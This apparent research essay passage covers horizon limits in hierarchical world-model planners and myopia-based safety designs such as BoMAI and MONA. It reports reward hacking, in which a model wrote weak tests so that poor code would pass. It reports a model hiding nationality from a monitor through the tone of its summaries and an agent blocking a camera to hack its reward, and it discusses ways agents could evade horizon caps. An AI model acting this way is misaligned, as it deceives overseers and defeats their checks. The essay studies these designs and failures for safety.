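To find out what each level represents, Zhang and colleagues froze the trained models and used probes, small networks that learn to recover facts about a scene from its latent state. An error of 0 means perfect recovery, and an error of 1 is no better than always guessing the average. The probes showed that the upper levels in the ant maze lose the leg pose but keep the position. In Four Rooms, the upper levels lost track of the distracting dot, which jumps to a random place every 35 steps on average. A model can predict the dot's path between jumps, but a longer prediction is more likely to include a jump.

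This selective abstraction occurred in three of the six environments tested. In the ant maze, Four Rooms and a task with a simulated humanoid, the fastest part of the scene changed 3 to 13 times as quickly as the slowest, and level 2 lost information about the fastest part. In Push-T, Cube and the DROID robot videos, the ratio was between 1.2 and 1.6, and level 2 kept about as much information as level 1. Six environments are too few to establish that speed is the cause, and a fast movement can be predictable if it is regular.

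Training favours whatever is easy to predict, whether or not a later task needs it. Losing information about the leg pose doesn't matter for reaching a place in the maze, but on DROID the encoder lost information about the robot, which Zhang and colleagues call slow-feature collapse. Differences between recordings accounted for 75% of the variation in latent states on DROID, compared with 28% on Cube, where the background barely changes.

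They also prove that no penalty that depends only on the overall distribution of latent states, as SIGReg does, can rule out this collapse. An encoder could give every room its own code while the codes across all rooms still followed the required distribution. A predictor that copied its input would then make no errors.

The inverse-dynamics term, which trains a network to infer the robot's actions, penalizes this collapse. If the encoder's code identifies only the room, the network can only guess the average action for that room. Zhang and colleagues scale the actions so that this guess has an error of about 1, and at level 1 they multiply the error by 100. A collapsed encoder therefore has a large loss that a better one can reduce. However, the term requires recordings with action labels. The researchers also tried a term that needs no labels and rewards change over time. It kept the predictor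 responsive to actions, but the resulting plans were not clearly better than leaving the arm still.

Since the researchers could not carry out the plans on DROID, they scored each one by how closely its path for the robot's hand followed the expert's:

$$\text{fidelity}=\frac{d(\text{still},\text{expert})-d(\text{plan},\text{expert})}{d(\text{still},\text{expert})}$$

Here d is the Fréchet distance, which measures how far apart two paths get when a point moves forward along each of them. A score of 100% means the plan matches the expert's path, 0% means it is as good as not moving, and a negative score means it is worse than not moving. If the distance from the expert's path is 40 cm for staying still and 28 cm for a plan, the plan scores 30%. In one set of tests, a flat model with the inverse-dynamics term scored 31%. The only reported final score for a model that relied on SIGReg alone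 was −81%.

With the inverse-dynamics term, two-level H-JEPA scored higher than both the flat model and HWM on 16 clips that the researchers had chosen for good lighting and clearly visible objects. This is weak evidence that it would complete more tasks. A plan can follow nearly the whole path and still miss the grasp. When the researchers tested the score on Cube, where they could observe the outcome, no attempt below a certain fidelity succeeded, and most attempts above it also failed.

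### Better scores from the model, no better results

A plan's predicted distance to the goal contains errors, and a thorough search may find plans that look good only because of those errors. Li and colleagues studied this problem in two-level H-JEPA on Push-T. They kept the world model unchanged but replaced most of the search with networks that propose a set of plans in one pass. The world model scores the proposals, and the planner takes the best one. They trained the networks to reduce the predicted distance to the goal while staying close to recorded actions.

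| Top-level planner | Predicted cost | Difference from the expert's first macro-action | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| H-JEPA's own search | 16.9 | 4.23 | 42% |
| Best of 32 learned proposals | 73.7 | 1.25 | 48% |
| One learned proposal | 278.9 | 1.20 | 19% |
| Best of 32 random plans | 275.0 | 6.74 | 0% |
| Expert's recorded actions | 215.0 | 0 | not tested |

H-JEPA's own search found plans with less than a quarter of the predicted cost of the learned proposals, but those plans succeeded less often. The expert's actions do lead to the goal, so an accurate model would give them a cost near zero, but H-JEPA's model gave them 215. The search apparently reached a predicted cost of 16.9 by finding unusual actions whose cost the model underestimated, even though H-JEPA clips every macro-action to the range seen in training.

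The difference between 42% and 48% is not statistically significant on 150 tasks, and the level 1 planner also differed between the two conditions. A second test supports the explanation better. Li and colleagues refined the 32 learned proposals with five steps of gradient descent, which reduced the predicted cost from 73.7 to 23.2. Over 350 tasks, the success rate was 50.6% with the extra steps and 51.1% without them.

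Predicted cost is still useful for choosing among plausible plans. As the number of learned proposals grew from 1 to 32, the cost of the best one fell from 279 to 74 and success rose from 19% to 48%. Predicted cost seems to become less reliable when the search moves far from the behaviour the model was trained on. In a hierarchy, errors can also spread, because the top level's mistaken prediction becomes a subgoal for the level below.

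The search method accounts for a large part of H-JEPA's failures. With the best version of the learned proposals, the success rate of two-level models rose from 41% to 65% on Push-T over 750 tasks, and from 45% to 79% in the ant maze over 150. Episodes also ran about 10 to 19 times faster, except on Cube. The world models were unchanged, so the earlier success rates understated what they could support. On Push-T with four levels, however, no planner exceeded about 1%, which suggests that the world model is at fault there.

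### How long the tasks are

Success generally falls as tasks get longer, with or without hierarchy. HWM's success rate on Push-T fell from 89% to 61% as the distance tripled. The rate for HIQL, a system that sets subgoals, fell from 55% to 20%. The simpler version of FF-JEPA is an exception, since its success rate rose from 77% at 25 steps to 89% at 75. Masip and colleagues suspect that it does worse on short tasks because it takes three past subgoals as input, which a short episode doesn't provide.

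Even a fairly high success rate shrinks quickly over a long task. If a job consisted of ten stretches, each as hard as Push-T at 75 steps, and any one failure made the whole job fail, HWM's 61% success rate per stretch would fall to 0.7% overall, and FF-JEPA's 92% would fall to about 42%. A planner that could recover from its failures would do better.

These tasks are all much shorter than the tasks that motivate limits on an agent's horizon. An expert needs an average of 82 primitive steps in the ant maze and 20 on Cube, and the DROID clips last about seven seconds. The safety argument for such limits uses the example of a ten-year objective, which is about 44 million times as long as a DROID clip.

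## Does hierarchy make a horizon limit meaningless?

A ten-year plan is a long way from a seven-second robot clip, but there is an argument that stacked levels could cover the distance while every level stays short-sighted. In that case, a limit on planning depth would limit nothing that matters. The argument has three premises:

1. Planning depths multiply. If one step at each level covers a whole plan of the level below, a stack of short plans covers a very long time.
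2. A level with a short plan can serve a distant end, as long as its target already takes that end into account.
3. An agent that keeps replanning acts for much longer than any one of its plans covers.

If all three premises hold, an agent built entirely from ten-step planners could work towards a goal years away. Each holds under certain conditions, and those conditions determine which limits still work.

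### Depths multiply

Suppose every level plans H steps ahead, and one step at each upper level covers a full plan of the level below. Level 1 reaches H primitive steps. One level-2 step is then H primitive steps long, so a level-2 plan reaches H × H. Every further level multiplies the reach by H again, and the top level, L, reaches

$$R_L=H^L$$

primitive steps. With ten-step plans and primitive steps of one second, the reach grows like this:

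| Level | Length of one step | Reach of a ten-step plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 second | 10 seconds |
| 2 | 10 seconds | 100 seconds |
| 3 | 100 seconds | 17 minutes |
| 4 | 17 minutes | 2.8 hours |
| 5 | 2.8 hours | 28 hours |
| 6 | 28 hours | 12 days |
| 7 | 12 days | 116 days |
| 8 | 116 days | 3.2 years |

The eight plans contain only 80 steps in total, while a flat planner would need 100 million steps to plan equally far ahead. Adding levels can offset a stricter depth limit. If each level could plan only five steps, eight levels would reach four and a half days, but twelve would reach almost eight years.

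Real levels rarely have equal depths. In general, if a level-1 step covers d₁ primitive steps, and a step at level ℓ covers s_ℓ steps of the level below, the top level's reach is

$$R_L=H_L\cdot d_1\cdot s_2\cdot s_3\cdots s_L$$

The depths of the lower levels don't appear in this formula. A lower level only has to plan far enough to cover one step of the level above.

It is unclear whether anyone could train such a stack, because level 8 would need a model that predicts the result of a 116-day step. In the simulated tasks, Zhang and colleagues train H-JEPA on samples that contain four top-level states, and therefore three top-level steps. A three-step sample for level 8 would last 347 days, and a thousand samples that didn't overlap would take about 950 years to record. Many agents working in parallel could record them sooner, and a model might learn some long steps from written accounts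 of projects instead of its own experience. Still, the longest step in H-JEPA covers 40 primitive steps, and on Push-T the models with steps of that length almost always failed.

### Reach in working planners

The maze planner in *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* fits the multiplication premise exactly, because its lower level plans ten steps and one upper-level step covers ten. On the hardest mazes, the upper level plans 47 steps and so reaches 470 primitive steps, compared with 250 for the flat planner. Hierarchy lengthened the reach by 88%, although the upper level plans less than a fifth as many steps as the flat planner. On the easy and medium mazes, the reach grew from 150 to 250 and from 200 to 350. In all three cases, the upper level's initial plan ends 15 steps short of the run budget, so there was little reason to plan further.

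In H-JEPA, adding levels barely changes the reach. The table gives the top level's starting depth in its own steps, then its reach in primitive steps.

| | 1 level | 2 levels | 3 levels | 4 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant maze | 23 deep, reach 115 | 9 deep, reach 90 | 5 deep, reach 100 | 3 deep, reach 120 |
| Four Rooms | 23 deep, reach 115 | 12 deep, reach 120 | 6 deep, reach 120 | 3 deep, reach 120 |
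| Push-T | 15 deep, reach 75 | 8 deep, reach 80 | 4 deep, reach 80 | 2 deep, reach 80 |

Zhang and colleagues used the extra levels to make the search easier, not to look further ahead. On Cube, the reach is 20 steps throughout because the planner skips every level above the second. In the ant maze, adding a second level shortened the reach. The tasks in the table take an expert about 75 to 82 steps, and every planner starts with a plan at least that long.

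Hierarchy therefore separates depth from reach. A designer can use it to extend a planner's reach with little extra computation, but doesn't have to. Even without that extension, a depth limit can shorten one planner's reach and leave another's unchanged. A rule that allowed no level more than five steps would cut the flat planner's reach in the ant maze from 115 primitive steps to 25. The three-level planner, which succeeds four times as often as the flat one, starts with depths of 5, 2 and 2, so it would keep its reach of 100.

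Computing time is no better a guide to how far a system plans. Li and colleagues timed H-JEPA's original search in the ant maze. With two levels, the top level took 48 of an episode's 79 seconds. With four levels, the top level took 19 of 93 seconds, even though its plans reached further.

### A one-step planner with a distant aim

A planner can look one step ahead and still behave as though it had planned for ever. The proof comes from work on reward shaping, which means giving an agent extra rewards to help it learn. Shaping can go wrong if the agent starts to collect the extra rewards and neglects the task. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards avoid this. The designer picks any function Φ that gives each state a number, called its potential, and for every move from state s to state s′ adds

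$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

"Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations" (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) proves that optimal policies stay the same when the extra reward for each step is the discounted potential of the next state minus the potential of the current state. It also proves that no other form of extra reward guarantees this in every environment. The paper shows how to build potentials from subgoals or from the distance to a goal, which is close to what the upper level of a hierarchical planner supplies.

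To see why it works, add up the discounted extra rewards over n steps. Each state's potential enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so everything between the first and last states cancels:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{n-1}\gamma^{t}F(s_t,s_{t+1})=\gamma^{n}\Phi(s_n)-\Phi(s_0)$$

Over an endless run with γ below 1, the first term on the right goes to zero. Only −Φ(s₀) remains, and it is the same whatever the agent does. In tasks that end, the final state must have a potential of zero for this to hold. Over a short plan, the first term does not vanish and has exactly the form of a terminal value, so shaping the plan is another way of adding one.

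Now let Φ be V*, the highest expected discounted reward obtainable from each state. An agent that looks one step ahead, and ignores all later rewards, chooses the action a with the highest

$$\mathbb{E}\left[R(s,a)+\gamma V^*(s')\right]-V^*(s)$$

The last term is the same for every action, so it doesn't affect the choice. The rest is what the Bellman equation maximises, so the best one-step choice is also the best choice for the whole future. Optimal actions score zero and all others score less. An agent that plans one step ahead and maximises a single reward therefore acts as a perfect planner with an unlimited horizon would.

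For example, suppose a robot stands in a corridor with a charger ten steps to its right. It receives a reward of 1 on arrival and nothing before, and γ is 0.9. Without shaping, a robot that looks one step ahead scores both left and right at zero. The optimal value is 0.387 at the robot's position, 0.430 one step to the right and 0.349 one step to the left. With these values as potentials, a step to the right scores 0.9 × 0.430 − 0.387, which is zero, and a step to the left scores about −0.07. The robot walks straight to the charger, although its predictions don't include the charger until the last step.

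The potentials have to be more accurate when the goal is farther away. Ten steps from the charger, the robot is sure to choose the correct direction if every potential is within 0.04 of the true value. At fifty steps, the values on either side are so similar that the errors must stay below 0.0006. The same difficulty makes nearby subgoals useful when an agent has to estimate values.

*Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025) points out that using V* as the potential is circular, because obtaining V* requires solving the problem first. A hierarchy avoids this circularity because a different part of the system can solve the problem. For most of an H-JEPA episode, the final goal doesn't appear in level 1's score. Even if the top level planned three years ahead, level 1 would still search for two steps that lead to a nearby state.

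Li and colleagues' experiments suggest that the top level needs a different kind of planning from the levels below. They compared two sorts of network for proposing plans. One outputs all the steps at once, while the other outputs a step, predicts its result with the world model, and then chooses the next. At the top of two-level models, the step-by-step network raised success from 56% to 65% on Push-T, where plans start with 8 steps, and from 92% to 100% in Four Rooms, where they start with 12. It made no difference in the ant maze, where they start with 9. At the lower levels, where the target is two steps away, it brought no significant improvement in any environment.

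The corridor robot also shows why behaviour is poor evidence of how far a planner looks ahead. Someone who watched only the robot's movements couldn't tell whether it planned one step ahead or a thousand. Different objectives can lead to the same optimal behaviour, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) identifies every change to a reward that leaves the optimal behaviour the same.

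### Replanning past the end of the plan

In the ant maze, H-JEPA is allowed 350 primitive steps per run, but its two-level version never plans more than 90 steps ahead. It replans every ten steps, so at a constant depth each plan would end ten steps later than the one before. A plan can extend past the point where the agent has to stop. For example, during the last 15 steps of a maze trial, HWM's lower level plans alone, always 50 steps ahead.

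A planner can act for a long time without acting well, since a series of sensible short plans can go in circles. *On the infinite horizon performance of receding horizon controllers* (Grüne and Rantzer, 2008) proves a condition under which repeated short plans do perform well over the long run. The proof assumes that the planner has a perfect model, that nothing happens by chance, and that every step has a cost of zero or more. The aim is to minimise the total undiscounted cost over an infinite future. The planner looks N steps ahead, replans after every step and uses no terminal value.

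Their condition compares the cost of a plan with the cost of its first step. There must be a number c such that, from every state, the cheapest plan of k steps costs at most c + 1 times as much as its own first step, for every k from 2 to N. The cheapest two-step plan must also cost at most c + 1 times as much as the cheapest single step. If, in addition,

$$(c+1)^{N-2}>c^{N}$$

then the planner's total cost exceeds the lowest possible total by at most the fraction

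$$\frac{c^{N}}{(c+1)^{N-2}-c^{N}}$$

Suppose the cost of a step is the remaining distance to a target. If the agent can halve that distance with each step, the costs add up to at most twice the first one, so c is 1. The guarantee then begins with three-step plans, which cost at most twice the optimum, and a ten-step planner is within 0.4% of the optimum. If each step shortens the distance by only a tenth, the costs can add up to ten times the first, so c is 9. There is then no guarantee for plans of fewer than 44 steps, and getting within 0.3% of the optimum takes 100. Shorter plans may still work well, because the theorem's condition is sufficient but not necessary.

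The result is different if every step costs 1 until the agent reaches the goal. From any state more than N steps from the goal, all N-step plans cost N, which is N times the cost of the first step. This requires c to be at least N − 1, and then the inequality fails for every N. The costs give the planner no basis for choosing a direction, and replanning from a nearby state doesn't change that.

Grüne and Rantzer explain that their condition requires the cost of the current step to contain enough information about the long-run optimum. Replanning therefore leads to distant goals when the score already points towards them, so the third premise depends on the second. A terminal cost can supply the missing information. They cite an earlier result that receding-horizon planning stays optimal over an infinite future if the terminal cost equals the optimal long-run cost, and extend it to terminal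 costs that are only approximately right.

Many objectives, such as keeping a plant's running costs low, have no target to reach. *Economic receding horizon control without terminal constraints* (Grüne, 2013) proves near-optimal performance for some of these too. The proof relies on a "turnpike" property, which roughly means that long optimal plans spend most of their time close to one best steady state, as drivers on long journeys spend most of their time on the motorway. A planner whose short plans get close to that state can stay near it by replanning.

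Experiments with learned world models are consistent with this. Alrasheed and colleagues' five-step planner could replan throughout a task, yet it did much better with nearby subgoals than with an image of a distant goal. FF-JEPA can finish tasks three times as long as its upper level's reach because its subgoals follow successful demonstrations. H-JEPA's ant-maze results don't show how far replanning can take the ant beyond the planner's reach, because its plans at the start of an episode are already long enough to cover the expert's average route.

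### Limits that hold up better

A limit on planning depth alone is easy to get around, because adding levels can restore the reach, and even one step is enough with a good enough target. Limits on the objective horizon and on the top level's reach are harder to get around.

If an agent's objective counts only what happens before a fixed date, adding levels may let it predict further, but nothing after that date affects its score. The lower levels get their targets from a top level with the same objective, so those targets don't encode any later aims either. Replanning doesn't move the date, so the agent has less left to plan for as the date approaches.

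A rolling limit, such as "the next hour", is weaker because the hour starts again with each plan. An agent that carried out its whole plan would reach the last minute and then have no reason to save its battery, but one that keeps replanning always has an hour left. Grüne and Rantzer's planner has a rolling limit, and under their condition its performance comes close to the infinite-horizon optimum.

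Even so, a rolling limit rules out sacrifices that take too long to pay off. Suppose a project costs 1 per step for 60 steps and then earns 5 per step for ever, and the alternative is to do nothing. Over a window of N steps, where N is more than 60, the project is worth

$$5(N-60)-60$$

This is positive only if N is greater than 72. An agent with a 60-step window therefore rejects the project every time it plans, however long the agent runs, while an agent with an 80-step window accepts it. A short window removes the reason to seek influence that would be useful only much later, but not influence that is useful enough along the way to justify the effort of gaining it. A terminal value that gave credit for a half-finished project would also defeat the limit, because the agent could then accept the project without predicting any of its earnings.

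A limit on the top level's reach means the same thing however many levels there are, provided the designer counts the reach in primitive steps. With a limit of 100, H-JEPA could plan 20 top-level steps with one level, 5 with three and 2 with four. The lower levels also stay within the limit, because their plans normally end at or before the top level's first subgoal. But reach measures only how far a planner predicts. The corridor robot has a reach of one step and would satisfy any such limit, so a designer also has to know where the targets and terminal values come from.

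The lower levels' objectives may not reward planning beyond their subgoals. H-JEPA's level 1 normally scores a plan by how close it comes to a subgoal ten primitive steps away. That score doesn't favour collecting resources for later or avoiding a shutdown after the subgoal. If the top level's plan included either of these, level 1 would carry out its part, but the reason for it would be in the top level's objective. This narrows down where a designer has to place a limit.

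Some lower levels are not limited in this way. Director's worker learns a terminal value that extends beyond its eight steps, and FuN's worker receives reward from the game as well as from its manager. Limiting the upper level in such systems does not remove the worker's own objective.

### Has the foresight only moved?

If the reasons for long-range behaviour come from whatever sets the targets, the short-sightedness of the rest of the system may not matter for safety. Two AI safety researchers, Evan Hubinger and Eliezer Yudkowsky, disagreed about a broader version of this question in an online discussion of Hubinger's proposal to build powerful "myopic" systems, which optimise only their immediate output. Such a system might imitate the answer that a trusted human would give after consulting a vast number of copies of themselves. Hubinger hoped that it could solve problems with far-reaching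 consequences without acquiring long-term aims of its own.

Another participant read Yudkowsky as proposing a kind of conservation law. If a system's plans bring about specific, far-off results, something in the system must have reasoned about those results. Either the parts aren't really myopic, or together they form a reasoner that isn't. On this view, Hubinger had moved the foresight into the humans and their copies, who would then be either dangerous or not capable enough.

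Hubinger agreed that an action large enough to end the danger from advanced AI would take foresight. But he argued that a myopic system could supply it, because the system could use prediction and search to reason about the distant future like any other optimiser. He cared about the system not deceiving anyone. He was describing a planner with a long reach and a short objective horizon, like the walker who cared only about staying dry for the first minute.

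A participant who argued Yudkowsky's side replied that ability and danger are hard to separate. If the process the system imitates would deceive people in some situations, an accurate imitation would too. An imitation too rough to copy the deception would probably also be too rough to copy the useful planning. Hubinger accepted that imitating a deceptive process produces deception, and said the answer was to imitate one that isn't deceptive. He said the trusted humans and their copies can't do the work directly because that would be far too inefficient.

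Yudkowsky objected that accurate copies of a trustworthy person would arrive many years too late, and that imperfect copies would kill everyone if they were scaled up to do vast amounts of work. Hubinger shared the concern about plain imitation, since a system that behaves like a trusted person may have quite different aims. He thought there were natural kinds of agent that would imitate safely, and that the harder task was to make sure training produced one. He also cited Alex Turner's proof that the general tendency of agents to seek resources and power disappears when their objectives score their actions and observations instead of the state of the world. Hubinger added that this wouldn't be enough by itself.

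Hierarchical planners support the narrower claim that limiting a planner's horizon moves foresight elsewhere instead of removing it. Whenever a short-sighted planner served a distant goal, the information about that goal came from another source: a top-level search in H-JEPA, expert demonstrations in FF-JEPA, and a ready-made set of optimal values in the corridor. These systems have nobody to deceive, so this evidence doesn't settle whether foresight brings deception.

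FF-JEPA is the closest of them to Hubinger's proposal, because its upper level imitates demonstrations rather than searching. How far its foresight can be trusted depends on the demonstrators and on how well it imitates them. The top levels of HWM and H-JEPA instead search for whatever sequence of steps ends nearest to the goal, so a designer who wants to restrict their foresight has to restrict the top level itself.

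## Ways to cap the top level, and what each one limits

Suppose a designer has built every level of a planner and can read its settings. The most direct restriction on the top level, L, is a cap on its reach. If that level plans H_L steps ahead, and one of its steps covers at most D_L primitive steps, the designer requires that

$$H_L\cdot D_L\le T$$

where T is the longest stretch of time any plan may cover. The table applies a cap of 100 primitive steps to a planner built like H-JEPA, in which a level-1 step covers 5 primitive steps and each level's steps are twice as long as those of the level below.

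| Top level | Step length | Largest depth allowed | Reach at that depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 20 | 100 |
| 2 | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| 3 | 20 | 5 | 100 |
| 4 | 40 | 2 | 80 |
| 5 | 80 | 1 | 80 |
| 6 | 160 | none | none |

A sixth level can't exist, because its shortest possible plan would cover 160 primitive steps. If every level's steps are s times as long as those below, and a level-1 step covers d₁ primitive steps, the number of levels can't exceed

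$$1+\log_s\frac{T}{d_1}$$

which here is 5.3. Extra levels can get around a limit on each level's depth, but under this cap they only leave the top level with fewer steps to plan.

Rounding makes the cap stricter for some planners than for others. H-JEPA's four-level planner starts the ant maze with a depth of 3 and a reach of 120. A cap of 100 would cut its depth to 2 and its reach to 80, slightly less than the 82 steps an expert needs on average. The three-level planner would keep its reach of 100.

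### What else has to be fixed

The formula limits how far ahead the planner simulates, but the agent can still work towards more distant outcomes unless the designer also blocks several other ways those outcomes can influence its choices.

A terminal value can make a planner account for rewards beyond the steps it simulates. Suppose an investment costs 1 now and pays 20 after 12 steps. A planner with a 10-step window counts only the cost, scores the investment at −1 and declines it. If a terminal value adds 15 for holding the investment at step 10, the score becomes 14 and the agent invests, although its simulation never includes the payment. Scoring the plan's final state by its distance to a goal image that the plan can't reach can have the same effect. To cap the horizon at T, the designer can keep terminal values as long as they count nothing after T. If T is 100, for example, a planner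 that simulates 10 steps could still use an estimate of the rewards in steps 11 to 100.

Options need a forced stop because an average duration doesn't limit how long they can run. A plan of two options that each stop with probability 1/40 per step averages 80 steps, but about 28% of these plans would exceed a cap of 100. A timer that ends every option after 50 steps would enforce the cap, but the option model needs to include the timer too. Otherwise the planner might choose an option for a reward at its 150th step, and the agent would keep starting options that the timer ends before the reward.

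The goal also has to expire. If a goal picture stays in force until the agent reaches it, the agent can pursue it for 10,000 steps through a series of plans that each satisfy the cap. The designer can set a deadline after which the picture no longer affects the score, and must then decide what the agent should do instead, such as shut down. A run budget alone is not enough, since the agent may use its last steps to start something that continues without the agent.

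A run should not inherit anything that lets it continue an earlier run's work, such as notes or a half-built machine. Otherwise, the agent can pursue a project that no single run has time to finish. *Open Problems with Myopia*, an essay about agents that ignore the future, describes a subtler problem. A button gives the agent 1 point in the current episode and takes away 10 in the next. An agent that counts only the current episode should press it, but it may not if it assumes that its predecessor reasoned exactly as it does. If it presses, its predecessor probably did too, and its total is 1 − 10 = −9. If it refrains, its predecessor probably refrained, and its total is 0. The agent may therefore give up a point and spare the next episode a loss, even though it cares only about its own episode.

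The essay also considers an agent that doesn't know which episode it is in. If pressing the button takes 10 points from every episode after the thousandth, an agent that thinks it has more than a 10% chance of being in one of those episodes won't press it. A commenter on the essay argued that common training methods push agents towards pressing because they reinforce individual actions, while selection among whole policies might favour cooperation between episodes. No such button can exist if nothing carries over from one episode to the next. A designer can arrange this in a simulator, but a robot in a real warehouse makes changes that carry over to later episodes.

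Finally, the agent must not create new levels during use, as an agent built on Sutton's OaK design might. If it saves an 80-step plan as an option, and a new level learns to plan five such options ahead, that level has a reach of 400 steps, even though the original levels still pass the designer's check. A program could allow new options safely only if it recorded each option's maximum duration in primitive steps and repeated the check for whichever level was then the highest.

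### A fixed end or a moving window

T can be a fixed end, such as step 100 of the run, or the length of a window that moves forward with every new plan. A 10-step moving window rules out the 12-step investment for the whole run. An agent with a fixed end at step 100 will buy the investment up to step 88 but not afterwards. If it can hold only one investment at a time, it can complete eight in the run. A fixed end therefore allows slow projects, but only until too few steps remain to finish them.

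A moving window can also make an agent change its plan without learning anything new, which is called time inconsistency. Suppose the agent can collect 5 points at step 8, or leave them and collect 20 at step 12. At step 0, a 10-step window includes only the 5 points, so the agent plans to take them. From step 2 onwards, the window includes both rewards, so the agent prefers to wait.

An agent that foresaw this at step 0 would count the change as a loss of 5 points. It would have reason to give up almost that many points to prevent it, perhaps by destroying the larger reward. Most of the planners in the earlier sections would not foresee the change, because they simulate a plan as though they will carry out all of it, but a more capable planner might. A fixed end avoids the problem because the agent counts the same rewards at every moment. It always prefers the 5 points if the end is at step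 10, and the larger reward if the end is at step 20.

A fixed end requires the agent to keep track of time. An agent with money to spend should invest at step 50 but not at step 95, even if nothing else has changed. If its value estimate doesn't take the remaining time as an input, it values both situations the same, and the agent may invest too late. The training program also has to treat the last step as a real end. If it treats that step as an interruption and adds an estimate of the rewards that would have followed, the agent learns to value what happens after the cap.

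### An agent in a sealed room

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, designed an agent with a fixed end and proved theorems about how it would behave. They wanted to avoid a danger of powerful reward-maximising agents, which is that such an agent might seize control of its own rewards and neutralise anyone who could interfere. Their agent, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types in replies and a reward between 0 and 1. At step j of episode i, it chooses its actions to maximise

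$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j'=j}^{m-1} r_{(i,j')}\right]$$

which is the expected reward over the rest of the episode. Here m is the number of steps in an episode.

To leave the room, the operator presses a button that ends the episode. The door opens only after BoMAI has received a reward of 0 for any remaining steps. BoMAI might persuade the operator to do something outside, but by then it has already received all the rewards it tries to maximize. Power over the outside world is therefore useless to it, although it could still seek power inside the room.

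This limit is on the objective, so it would also hold for a hierarchical version whose top level maximised only the current episode's reward. BoMAI carries memories between episodes so that it can learn, but it uses them only to earn reward in the current episode. *Open Problems with Myopia* suggests that BoMAI might avoid the reasoning in the button example because it plans with only its most probable world model. A commenter doubted this, since an agent might consider it most probable that it is in a simulation.

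The sealed room is not enough, because BoMAI acts on what its world model predicts. One model might predict the reward that the operator types, while another might predict the number that ends up in the computer's memory. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, both models fit the evidence equally well. If BoMAI used the second model, it could expect to gain by tricking the operator into starting a process outside the room that later changes the memory.

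To make BoMAI favour the first kind of model, Cohen and colleagues penalise the memory that a model uses to make predictions during an episode. A model that uses ℓ memory cells starts with a weight proportional to βˡ, where β is between 0 and 1. With β at 0.5, a model that needs 20 more cells than another starts with about a millionth of the other's weight. Memory used between episodes is not penalised, so a model can save memory by treating the outside world as frozen during an episode and updating it afterwards. In such a model, outside events cannot affect that episode's reward.

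The probability that BoMAI eventually uses only such harmless models provably approaches 1 as β approaches 0, if any sufficiently accurate harmful model needs more memory than the true model. The theorem doesn't give a time by which BoMAI settles on harmless models, so it doesn't rule out harmful models early on.

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, extended the penalty to the number of internal states in a model's program, because these can serve as memory. They also looked for evidence on the memory assumption in ten successful agents for simulated tasks. The widest layer of the agent's neural network had 8 to 24 units for tasks with two to four state variables, and 400 and 1,600 units for the two tasks with 24 variables. They call this evidence preliminary. It compares unrelated tasks, whereas the assumption is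 about modelling the same room with and without the world outside.

In some episodes, a human mentor chooses BoMAI's actions, more often when BoMAI expects to learn a lot from the mentor. Cohen and colleagues prove that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would, while the chance of needing the mentor falls to zero. But the proof requires BoMAI to consider more possible worlds than any real computer could handle. BoMAI also has an incentive to give answers that convince the operator, whether or not they are correct. The researchers think people could handle this by trial and error, for instance by asking BoMAI in a later episode for the best argument against its earlier proposal.

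### Approval in place of foresight

BoMAI's operator can reward only what happens before the door opens, but that can include a judgement about what an answer will lead to. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, developed a training method at Google DeepMind that relies on such judgements. MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. In each state s, the agent learns to choose the action a with the highest

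$$r^{I}(s,a)+r^{A}(s,a)$$

where r^I is the immediate reward and r^A is the approval of an overseer, who estimates how much the action will help later on. Rewards from later steps don't count. Approval works like a terminal value supplied by a person, so MONA deliberately lets the agent respond to outcomes beyond its horizon, but only to those the overseer can foresee.

MONA targets multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want, through several steps that work only in combination. Farquhar and colleagues compared it with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments. In each, the two methods used the same rewards and differed only in how far ahead the agent optimised.

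In the first environment, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned reward for correct tests, even if they didn't cover the whole problem, and for code that passed. Under ordinary training, it learned to write tests so simple that poor code could pass, which raised its measured reward, but the code did badly on the researchers' own tests. MONA led to lower measured reward and better code. The researchers had prompted the model to act as a bad programmer so that training had something to improve.

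The second environment involved loan applications. The model rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then used only the rewritten text to decide whether to grant the loan. In the artificial data, nationality predicted the right answer every time, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Under ordinary training, the model learned to signal nationality through the tone of its summary. It described a Welsh applicant's debts as very low relative to her income, but warned that an English applicant with identical finances had very little money to spare. When the researchers changed only the nationality label, performance dropped sharply for the ordinary agent but not for the MONA agent. MONA achieved roughly the best score possible without using nationality.

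The researchers once accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty, which rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, but the model still hid it. They suspect the model already tended not to mention nationality before this training.

The third environment, Camera Dropbox, tests longer horizons. An agent on a small grid earns 1 point for pushing a box into a hole and loses 0.01 per step. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. If the agent first blocks the camera with one box, it can then push both boxes into the hole. An agent that optimised one step at a time, with accurate approval, pushed in one box as intended. An agent with a long enough horizon learned to block the camera.

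With noise added to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to solve the task at all. Even with a lot of noise, some horizons gave good results without hacking. A designer would therefore need a horizon long enough for the task but too short for the hack. In this grid, the researchers could find that range by testing because they already knew what the hack was.

For horizons longer than one step, the objective becomes

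$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=i}^{i+M}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,r^{I}(s_j,a_j)\;+\;r^{A}(s_{i+M+1},a_{i+M+1})\right]$$

where i is the current step and M sets the length of the window. This is a moving window with approval at its end. Under discounting, later rewards fade gradually, but here any reward beyond the window counts for nothing. Some influence can still get in. The agent's later actions within the window will aim at rewards beyond it, and the agent has to take those actions into account now. Farquhar and colleagues find this effect hard to predict but expect it to be more benign than ordinary long-range optimisation.

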